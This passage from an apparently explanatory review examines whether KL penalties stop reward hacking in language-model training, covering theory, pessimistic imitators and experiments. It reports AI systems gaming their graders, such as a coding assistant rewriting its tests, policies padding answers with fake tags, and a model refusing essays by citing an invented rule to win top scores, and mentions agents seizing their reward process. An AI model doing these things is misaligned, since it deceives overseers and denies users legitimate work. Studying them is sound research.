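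*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that deployment could also create heavy tails through feedback loops, when a system changes the environment it learns from, as a recommendation algorithm does on a social network.

### Bounded rewards and stronger penalties

Many rewards are bounded. A test suite that returns pass or fail has only two possible scores, and developers can clip a reward model's output. Kwa and colleagues accept that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. They also acknowledge that a model with a finite context window has only finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards are always bounded in a strict sense. In practice, the protection depends on how high the bound is. Clipping rewards at 1,000 in the heavy-tailed example would still let a policy gain about 10 units at a KL of 0.15 nats.

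Tightly bounding the reward prevents that trade. If rewards run from 0 to 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the gain in average reward must approach zero as the KL does. But a bounded reward can still be wrong. The coding assistant that rewrites its tests earns a perfect score of 1, and a weak penalty will let it do so every time.

Clipping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where profits really are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. Clipping also has to apply to each output. If developers instead pass the average reward through a function that levels off, a policy can get nearly all the available reward from a few extreme outputs at almost no KL. Any real improvement that adds KL then lowers its score.

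Another reply is to penalise the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL. In the table's heavy-tailed case, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 in the first row to about a billion in the last, while the KL falls toward zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in average reward is at most √(χ² · Var(U)), where the variance is taken under the reference. That variance is 0.75 here, so any policy that gains 15 must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 300.

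Zhang and colleagues prove a related bound for the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limiting case and log(1 + χ²) as the case of order 2. For any order above 1, a limit on the divergence keeps the average reward finite, provided the tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to scale. That condition allows many heavy tails but excludes power laws such as 1/t³. The bound doesn't shrink to zero as the policy approaches the reference, and it covers only the proxy, so it doesn't guarantee that utility improves.

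Their experiments give some support to the stronger penalties. The experiments used a small reward model whose scores were raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, with their signs kept, to give them heavy tails. With a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed during training. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they mostly rose and levelled off. But every run used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL. The Rényi penalty was therefore at least as strong as the KL penalty for any given policy, which may explain some of the Rényi runs' stability.

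Learning theory has not settled the heavy-tailed case either. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-regularised learning with inaccurate reward models, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails as an open problem. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead makes the reward model deliberately pessimistic, and policies trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one.

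### Close to the imitation, far from the people

Even with a well-behaved reward, the choice of reference matters. A base model learns to predict what people write, which makes KL(people ‖ model) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ model) small. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL(policy ‖ people) can still be arbitrarily large.

Their example has two actions. Suppose trusted people never take a harmful action, and a model that imitates them takes it 0.5 per cent of the time. The KL from the people to the model is only 0.005 nats, an excellent fit. If a policy is identical to the model, the KL from the policy to the model is zero, but the KL from the policy to the people is infinite because the policy sometimes does what they never do. An optimiser can then increase the rate of harmful actions to 30 per cent while keeping the KL from the policy to the model within 1 nat.

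Cohen and colleagues prove in their main theorem that, for one idealised imitator, such mistakes fade extremely slowly as imitation improves. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every model a computer program can express. Each model starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The imitator then updates these weights on everything it has observed, including the actions of trusted people.

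Suppose an event that a short program can describe happens for the first time. For example, the coding assistant might open its first project with more than a million files. Each model of how people act has a twin that makes the same predictions until that event and afterwards predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. The twin fits all the data from before the event exactly as well as the original does. Its program is longer only by the code that recognises the event, computes the reward and searches for good actions up to a target value. If this code takes Δ extra bits, the twins hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's belief.

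A policy that switches to near-maximal reward at that moment therefore has a KL of at most Δ · log 2 nats from the imitator. This bound holds for the agent's whole remaining lifetime, because the switch adds to the KL only once and the twins predict everything the policy does afterwards. If Δ were 20, the bound would be about 14 nats. The policy can also imitate people until a suitable event arrives, which adds no KL.

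The argument does not depend on how the people actually behave. Even if they were perfectly safe in every situation, the imitator would still have to allow for them behaving differently in a new one.

### What more data would change

The bound doesn't depend directly on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses simple events, such as the arrival of a particular time step.

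Such an event could be very far in the future, which weakens the result for an agent with a normal lifespan, but some events in the near future are also simple. For example, the number of steps reaches a new power of two every time it doubles, and describing a power of two requires only its exponent. Between a billion steps and a trillion, the exponent goes from about 30 to about 40, which lengthens the description by less than one bit, so a thousand times more data adds less than a nat of safety against this kind of event.

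### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that near-maximal reward is available at a limited KL, but not whether a policy that gets such reward is bad. For that, Cohen and colleagues rely on other arguments, in particular that a capable agent could secure maximal reward permanently only by taking control of the process that assigns it. Where the highest reward comes from doing the job well, the theorem would mean that a limited KL still allows good performance.

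The size of the bound is uncertain too. Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part of the extra code as small, enough for a search procedure, Bayes's rule and a few conditions, but they don't give its length. The target value also needs a short description, which may mean choosing a reward further from the maximum. If the extra code came to 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, far more than developers usually allow for a single response. But a long-running agent at 0.01 nats per token would reach that total in about 69,000 tokens.

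The largest gap is between Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out, and a neural network. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite research suggesting that large networks share Solomonoff induction's preference for simple explanations. That preference makes the theorem relevant, but it doesn't show that a network assigns probability to "behave normally until this event, then maximise reward". A network might extend familiar behaviour into new situations with much more confidence than the ideal imitator would.

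### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a real model in their teacher experiment. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B both served as the reference and played the student. A small sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the agent, playing the teacher, received that score as its reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5, so the teacher could earn a steady reward by saying nothing, as long as the student also said nothing.

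They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too weak to change its behaviour, and a penalty strong enough to do so stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a hard KL budget into the policy, which sets how much of the remaining budget to use at each token. They ran three agents with a budget of 20 nats per episode and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

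The agents used most of their KL budget on the switch to silence. Staying silent then added almost no KL, because Mixtral itself assigns empty replies a higher probability once a transcript contains several. The 20-nat agents also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into each episode. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's teaching over the 10-nat agents' in 84.7 per cent of cases and over the 20-nat agents' in 88.7 per cent.

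The clearest evidence for counting total KL comes from comparing agents with the same KL per token. Budgets of 10 nats over 256 tokens and 20 nats over 512 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but the agents with the larger total budget fell silent more often.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agents were further from real people than from Mixtral. An always-silent teacher would be within 10 nats of the training data only if at least one in 22,026 comparable conversations featured such a teacher, which they find implausible. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure it. The theorem also involves an unprecedented event and a policy that is simple because it maximises reward, and the experiment had neither. The experiment supports the narrower claim that an imitator gives simple, repetitive behaviour enough probability for an optimiser to exploit.

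### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the reference. Their new reference, a pessimistic imitator, retains a set of the most credible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two models remain for the coding assistant. One gives a probability of 0.70 to repairing, 0.25 to asking and 0.05 to rewriting the test, and the other gives 0.60, 0.40 and 0. The pessimistic imitator then gives 0.60, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 0.85. With the remaining probability of 0.15, it hands the decision to a person.

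If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. In the example, a policy with a finite KL from the imitator never rewrites the test.

The imitator must retain any model with even a small share of the belief to keep the true model in the set with high probability. A more complex demonstrator gives the true model a smaller initial weight, so the imitator has to retain more rival models, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which introduced this imitator, proves that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. Requests therefore become rarer, but they may never stop. For example, a probability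 of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and still lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation. An ensemble of several trained networks is the natural candidate, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because every member might overlook the same possibility. They also accept that the method gives up some superhuman performance. In a LessWrong discussion of their work, one reader argued that where past rewards are a reliable guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. Another replied that rewards can be a guide where behaviour is not, because people can recognise a cure for malaria as a good outcome even if it took steps they would never have taken.

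*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a practical, related method that uses several real models. It draws a candidate answer from one of the models at random and accepts it more readily when the others also assign it high probability. If no candidate passes within R rounds, the system declines to answer. For any kind of unsafe output, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, where the developers choose s. With the two models above, s = 1 and one round, the procedure gives exactly the pessimistic probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0, and declines 15 per cent of the time. On long answers even harmless models may overlap very little, so the system could decline far more often. It also offers no protection against a prompt that makes all the models misbehave.

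Ebtekar and Cohen drop the KL limit and use the theorem's reasoning as a safeguard. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a reward of −L possible, where L is very large. When something simple happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out that this loss will follow. This lowers the value it predicts, and if that value falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. They prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimisation is never the first to cause a given event. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the event's description. The agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor while deferring less and less often. But it avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty, it is uncomputable, like Solomonoff induction, and it might build a successor that lacks the safeguard.

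Asking for help also works in more conventional settings. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives an algorithm for environments where some mistakes are permanent. Its average shortfall and its rate of help requests both fall toward zero over time, as long as it can transfer what it learns between similar situations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor, who may be too expensive at scale, and lets the agent abstain instead. Its guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it means little for anything as complex as text.

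## Experiments on whether the KL penalty prevents reward hacking

Proofs can establish which policies exist near a reference, but only experiments can show which ones training reaches. To detect reward hacking, researchers need the true reward as well as the proxy, and paying people to rate every answer throughout training would cost too much. Most experiments therefore replace human judgement with a large model, whose scores serve as the "gold" reward. The researchers train a weaker reward model, the proxy, on pairs of answers that the gold model has compared. They then train a policy on the proxy alone, score its answers with both models at intervals, and plot the scores against the KL from the starting policy. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is hacking the proxy.

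### The original experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. Write d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward closely followed

d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. For choosing the best of N samples by proxy score, the formula was d · (a − b · d), with different constants.

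Both curves rise, peak and then fall. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and returns to its starting level at d = exp(a/b). A policy whose gold reward peaks at 100 nats would therefore be no better at about 740 nats than it was before training. The best-of-N curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL of its peak. Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. Both formulas are fits to data, and the reinforcement-learning formula can't hold very close to the reference model, because its slope is infinite at d = 0, while the Fisher expansion makes the gain proportional to d there.

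Gao and his co-authors also varied the strength of the KL penalty. At a given KL, a penalty raised the policy's proxy reward but did not measurably improve its gold reward. The policy followed the same curve of gold reward against KL and stopped sooner, much as if they had ended training early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

A penalty that only stops the policy sooner could still help a developer. Without access to the gold reward, nobody knows where it peaks, and a run of fixed length may go far past that point. In the later experiments, it therefore matters both whether the penalty leaves a better policy at the end of training and whether it gives a better policy at the same KL.

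### Graders that a policy can fool

Ackermann and colleagues compared the KL penalty with no regularisation and with their own method, gradient regularisation. This method has no KL term and instead subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient of the average reward with respect to the network's parameters. They argue that undeserved high scores often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change such as odd formatting alters the score sharply. Penalising steep gradients steers training toward flatter regions, where they expect the proxy to be more accurate.

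The experiments used general instructions from AlpacaFarm and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the comparisons for the reward model and judged the trained policies against reference answers. In some GSM8K runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was given the correct solution and scored each answer from 1 to 5. In others, a fixed rule checked the final answer. Both GSM8K rewards added points for correct formatting. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and accuracy for GSM8K.

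| Task and grader | Policy size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
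| Mathematics, fixed rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

When a model judged the answers, Ackermann and colleagues found that the 1.5B policy trained without regularisation ended up far worse than it began. Unregularised training produced answers full of extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge. The KL penalty prevented this collapse and left the 1.5B policy 18 points better than before training. When the fixed rule graded the answers, the same penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points and barely changed the larger one's. The questions and policies were the same under both graders, so the value of the penalty depended on how easily the policy could fool the grader.

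The size of these differences is less certain than their direction. Only the 0.5B mathematics figures are averages over several runs. Ackermann and colleagues tried five values of β for the 1.5B instruction model, but only two for the 3B model and one, 0.05, for mathematics. A better-chosen β might narrow the gap between the KL penalty and gradient regularisation.

Early stopping also affects the two tasks differently. In the instruction experiments, each run was stopped according to its win rate during training. The KL penalty still added 8.6 points for the 3B model, so it helped beyond the effect of early stopping. The mathematics figures describe policies after training. In the 0.5B runs with a model judge and no regularisation, accuracy peaked early and then fell, so early stopping could have prevented some of that drop.

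*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* reports another large improvement from the KL penalty. The policy was a one-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger language model compared its summaries with human ones. Trained on an ordinary reward model without the penalty, the policy moved 193 nats from the reference and won 7.2 per cent of comparisons. With the penalty, it stayed within about 9 nats and won 40.2 per cent.

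### When stronger penalties don't help

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to predict those scores, then used it to train a Llama 3.1 8B policy with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At every weight, the policy hacked the trained judge in much the same way, and its score from the gold judge eventually fell.

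The trained judge had agreed closely with the gold judge on ordinary answers from a fixed dataset, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But training led the policy to produce answers different from those in the dataset.

The penalty may have failed because even its largest setting was weak relative to the scores. An answer that rises from 5 to 9 on the judge's scale gains 4 points, which at β = 0.1 offsets the penalty for 40 nats of KL. The algorithm also divides each answer's advantage, its score minus the average for its group, by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If that standard deviation is 0.5, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.05 on the original scale, and the same gain offsets the penalty for 80 nats. As more answers score close to 9, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty weakens further. Liu and colleagues plot this sweep against training steps, not KL,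 so it doesn't establish how far each policy had moved when its gold score fell.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports a sweep that stopped at even smaller values, with β set to 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01. The sweep trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. At 0.01, ordinary training raised the win rate from 15.7 to 21.0 per cent. Ackermann and colleagues, using the same model, task and gold reward model, tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 and reached 62.2 per cent with the best of them. The two studies may differ in other settings, such as training length and the amount of preference data, but the gap suggests that a sweep ending at 0.01 can miss the range in which the penalty works best.

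### Resetting the reference

Reference resets test whether the result of training depends only on the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. In theory, i rounds of training with resets at strength β lead to the same policy as one round at β/i with the original reference. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on the summarisation task, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The table gives win rates against human summaries.

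| Model | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with resets (TR-DPO) | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, GRPO with reference resets achieved a higher gold reward than GRPO with any fixed β tested. In one matched comparison, the reference was reset every 200 steps with β = 0.3, which after five rounds should lead to the same policy as a fixed β of 0.06. The two runs reached similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Lowering β on the same schedule while keeping the original reference worked better than a constant β but not as well as the resets.

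In their explanation, the reward climbs quickly after each reset and the gradient becomes large. When the reward levels off, further training brings the policy to a flatter region, where the proxy predicts the gold model's preferences better, and the next round starts from there. In a Pythia 1B run, the gradient norm, the policy's sensitivity to small parameter changes and the proxy's prediction error all fell together late in each round. Longer rounds also gave better results, as expected under this explanation.

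The theory behind the explanation assumes continuous actions and a smoothly varying true reward, neither of which fits text well. A proxy reward could also be wrong in a flat region, and then the method might encourage hacking. The strong results for gradient regularisation support the explanation better, since those experiments changed the gradient penalty directly.

Resets are not reliably better than an ordinary KL penalty. On the instruction task with the 3B model, resets scored 49.2 per cent and the ordinary penalty scored 52.8 per cent. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process three times for the 1.5B model, training a new initial policy and reward model each time. Resets scored lower than the ordinary penalty twice, by 2.8 and 0.5 points, and 3.9 points higher with the most accurate reward model.

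For DPO, resetting the reference model changed the win rate by less than two points in either direction. Gorbatovski and colleagues first proposed resets partly because DPO often lowers the probability of preferred answers along with rejected ones. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO gains little from resets because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks that a flatter solution could avoid.

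### The direction of the drift

Two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference model can differ greatly in quality if they have moved toward different answers. Ono and colleagues try to control which answers the policy moves toward. Their algorithm samples several answers to a prompt, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. If the proxy scores a bad answer above the average, the update makes that answer more likely.

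They therefore measure how easily the proxy could change its mind. The final layer of a reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of numerical features of the answer. For each answer they calculate

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where A is the answer's score minus the group average, h is its list of features and h̄ is the average list for the group. Δ is the smallest change in the final layer's weights that would move the answer to the other side of the average. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies A by 1 − ε/Δ. An answer with a large Δ keeps nearly all its influence, and one with Δ below the threshold ε pushes the policy the opposite way.

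With Pythia 1B and β = 0.01, SignCert-PO raised the final win rate from 21.0 to 60.0 per cent. Under ordinary training, the gold reward peaked at a KL near 100 nats and then fell, while the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own answers dropped toward 50 per cent, which is chance. With SignCert-PO, the accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The policy also ended with a higher gold reward than ordinary training reached at its peak, and at a much smaller KL, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would not have matched SignCert-PO.

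The KL penalty still mattered, since the gold reward collapsed with either method at β = 0.001. The new method also had mixed results on other models. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, it scored 66.0 per cent, about the same as ordinary training at 66.9 per cent, while a method that keeps the policy close to answers in the reward model's training data reached 78.3 per cent.

Experiments with the pessimistic reward model include a policy much further from the reference model. The training procedure repeatedly samples 64 answers, picks the one that the reward model scores highest, and adjusts the reward model to score such answers lower relative to typical ones while still fitting the human comparisons. A policy trained on the resulting reward model without a KL penalty moved 114 nats from the reference and won 40.8 per cent of comparisons. Adding a penalty kept the policy within 12 nats but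 lowered the win rate to 36.0 per cent.

Good policies therefore exist far from the reference, although this one was no better than the policy trained on the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, which won 40.2 per cent at 9 nats. The pessimistic method had a clearer advantage in a second task, writing positive film reviews, where it scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The classifier that scored these results had also labelled the training comparisons.

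### A pull toward the reference's mistakes

When a grader only accepts or rejects, the KL-regularised optimum keeps the reference model's relative odds among accepted answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied the consequences in *Wrong the Same Way* by training a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. There were only 64 questions, with 100 possible answers to each, so they could calculate every probability exactly. They made the grader accept the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each question.

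Before training, the model answered correctly 44 per cent of the time, and about 13 per cent of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each question, training without a KL penalty cut that share to 2.5 per cent and raised accuracy to 97.8 per cent. With a penalty of β = 0.3, the share ended at its original level and accuracy at 82.1 per cent. At that share, accuracy could not have exceeded about 87 per cent even if the checker had accepted every answer.

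The unpenalised model improved because its questions share parameters. Suppose the checker accepts "37" for only one question. Whenever the model answers "37" to any of the other 63, training makes that answer less likely, including on the question where it passes. In separate runs, Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network, and the results no longer depended on how many questions shared a wrong answer.

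If the checker accepts the same wrong answer to every question, training on no question lowers that answer's probability. In this setup, at a somewhat higher learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points. Pulling the model toward the reference's mix of answers would help here. It helps whenever that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach, but we can't tell from the KL which mix is better.

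This model is tiny, and Li and colleagues planted the errors that the checker accepts during its initial training. The experiment isolates a mechanism, but its percentages may not carry over to a large language model. The mechanism suggests why a KL penalty might increase hacking when a checker's mistakes are scattered and reduce it when one trick works everywhere.

### Stronger proxies and larger models

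Regularisation helped less when the proxy was better. Ono and colleagues found that their method helped most when the proxy was trained on little preference data. Ackermann and colleagues found that gradient regularisation most clearly outperformed the KL penalty when the reward model was weak. In their mathematics task, training with gradient regularisation and a 1.5B judge matched unregularised training with a 4B judge.

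Liu and colleagues saw the same trend without regularisation. Larger judges delayed hacking and produced a higher peak in gold reward, but every policy trained on a judge that scored answers without reasoning first eventually hacked it. An experiment with a strong proxy could therefore find no hacking because it ended too soon.

Most of these policies have between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. In Ono and colleagues' summary experiments, the gap between ordinary training and their method shrank from 39 points for the smallest model to about one point for a 3B model. But each proxy was built from the same base model as its policy, so the proxies improved as the policies got larger. The results do not show how well a KL penalty works when a very capable policy trains on a much weaker grader.

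### Limiting damage or correcting the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that keeping a policy near its reference only limits how hard it optimises the same flawed reward. They say this can suppress valuable improvements and obscures what the policy should optimise. Their alternative considers a range of rewards close to the proxy, measures how far the policy falls short of the best policy for each, and tries to make the largest shortfall small.

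In practice, the method adds a bonus to some sampled answers. Its highest gold reward during training was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. These peaks don't measure how far each policy's gold reward fell afterwards, which is where KL penalties made the largest difference in other experiments.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless use KL to decide how much to distrust the proxy. They rely on a standard inequality. If h(y) is the size of the proxy's error on answer y, then for any positive λ,

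E[ h ] ≤ (1/λ) · ( KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E₀[ exp(λh) ] ),

where E is the average under the trained policy and E₀ the average under the reference. Suppose the proxy is exactly right except on one reference answer in a million, which it overrates by 10 points. At a KL of 1 nat, the best choice of λ (about 1.15) gives an average error of at most 0.95 points. This matches the earlier result that a policy 1 nat away can give a one-in-a-million answer up to 9.5 per cent of the time. At 10 nats, the average error can reach 7.6 points.

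A KL penalty limits the damage from a wrong proxy, but only weakly at the distances many of these policies moved from the reference model. It doesn't correct the proxy's errors or distinguish good changes from bad ones. The penalty still added 54 points when a small model judged mathematics and 33 points when an ordinary reward model scored summaries, because training without it had ruined the policy in both cases. Once the penalty had prevented the collapse, gradient regularisation gained another 12 points on the mathematics by steering training toward different policies.

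### When the policy fools the gold reward too

All these comparisons rely on the gold reward, and Liu and colleagues found a case in which it failed. They trained some judges to write out their reasoning before scoring, using the gold judge's reasoning as examples. Policies trained on these judges seemed to avoid reward hacking, with gold scores that rose slowly for several hundred steps and then steeply.

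When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that Llama 3.1 8B had learned to fool both judges. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its refusal. The gold judge gave this the top score of 9. The model used the same strategy in all 100 examples they inspected. It also won about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark that used a different judge, GPT-4.1.

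Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against such tricks did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained these policies without a KL penalty and tested the penalty only with judges that did not reason, so it is unknown whether it would have kept the policy from finding this strategy.

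## Experiments on forgetting and on misalignment that spreads beyond the training task

Experiments on reward hacking mostly test a policy on the kind of prompt it was trained on. A safety margin would have to hold on other prompts too, because users will ask a coding assistant about their health or for help with a crime. A KL averaged over the training prompts gives no guarantee for other prompts, but it could still be a useful warning sign if policies that drift on the training task usually drift elsewhere as well.

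### Forgetting after training on a new task

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at older ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and coding, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

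Across dozens of settings for each method, reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more performance on the old ones, especially after training on mathematics. The reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

The best predictor of forgetting under both methods was the KL from the base model to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task's prompts. For the language models, a quadratic function of this KL explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The usual penalty uses the KL in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model to the base model.

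Training language models to convergence takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a smaller test from images of handwritten digits. A three-layer network had to label each image with any digit from 0 to 9 that had the same parity as the one shown. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising pictures of clothing together, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

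Many different policies are fully correct on this task. Suppose that for an even digit the network initially gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. A policy that always answers "0" and a policy that spreads its answers equally over the five even labels both score 100 per cent. The KL divergence from the original network, taken in the same direction as in the penalty, is 1.71 nats for the first policy and 0.11 for the second.

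One supervised version labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1". Another used two labels for each parity, and reinforcement learning rewarded any label with the right parity. Forgetting followed the same curve against KL with every training method, and the curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The figure was 93 per cent for KL with its arguments in the order the penalty uses, and 80 per cent for total variation distance.

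A Fisher-weighted distance between the old and new parameters reached only 58 per cent. This is surprising, because Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on the old task's inputs, where it should approximate the drift that matters. The parameters may have moved too far for the quadratic approximation to hold.

They also worked out which distribution over correct labels was closest to the original network's. It keeps the network's relative probabilities among the labels with the right parity, as the KL-regularised optimum for a pass-or-fail reward does when β is close to zero. A network trained with supervision on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Another network, trained to copy the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning, matched its teacher on both tasks. Forgetting therefore depended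 more on the output distribution the network learned than on the training algorithm.

### On-policy data

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training, but they doubt that KL explains why. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, and measured the average drop in scores on other tasks, including two safety tests. Supervised training on the puzzle raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's puzzle score by 25.5 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 36.4. Reinforcement learning raised the same model's puzzle score by 60.4 points, with no average drop on the other tasks.

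"Retaining by Doing" attributes reinforcement learning's low rate of forgetting to on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model as it currently is. Supervised training came close to the same low rate when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones. Training only on correct answers from the model before fine-tuning wasn't enough. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

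Shenfeld and colleagues also treat on-policy data as the central factor. They argue that a model that learns from its own answers shifts probability among answers it already gives, which keeps the KL small. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on a pass-or-fail reward ends at the fully correct policy closest to the starting point. The proof uses KL with its arguments in the same order as in the penalty. It also requires a condition on the shape of the set of available policies that neural networks generally don't meet.

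The disagreement is over whether the KL itself predicts forgetting. The table covers the two smaller models of Chen and colleagues. Each cell gives the KL from the initial model to the trained one, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Supervised, model's own initial answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
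| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning has both the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every row. But between the two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger KL caused less forgetting in four of the six rows. KL is an even less reliable predictor of forgetting when compared between rows. Llama moved 70.6 nats under reinforcement learning on arithmetic and lost nothing, while Qwen moved 3 nats under supervised training on general knowledge and lost 14 points.

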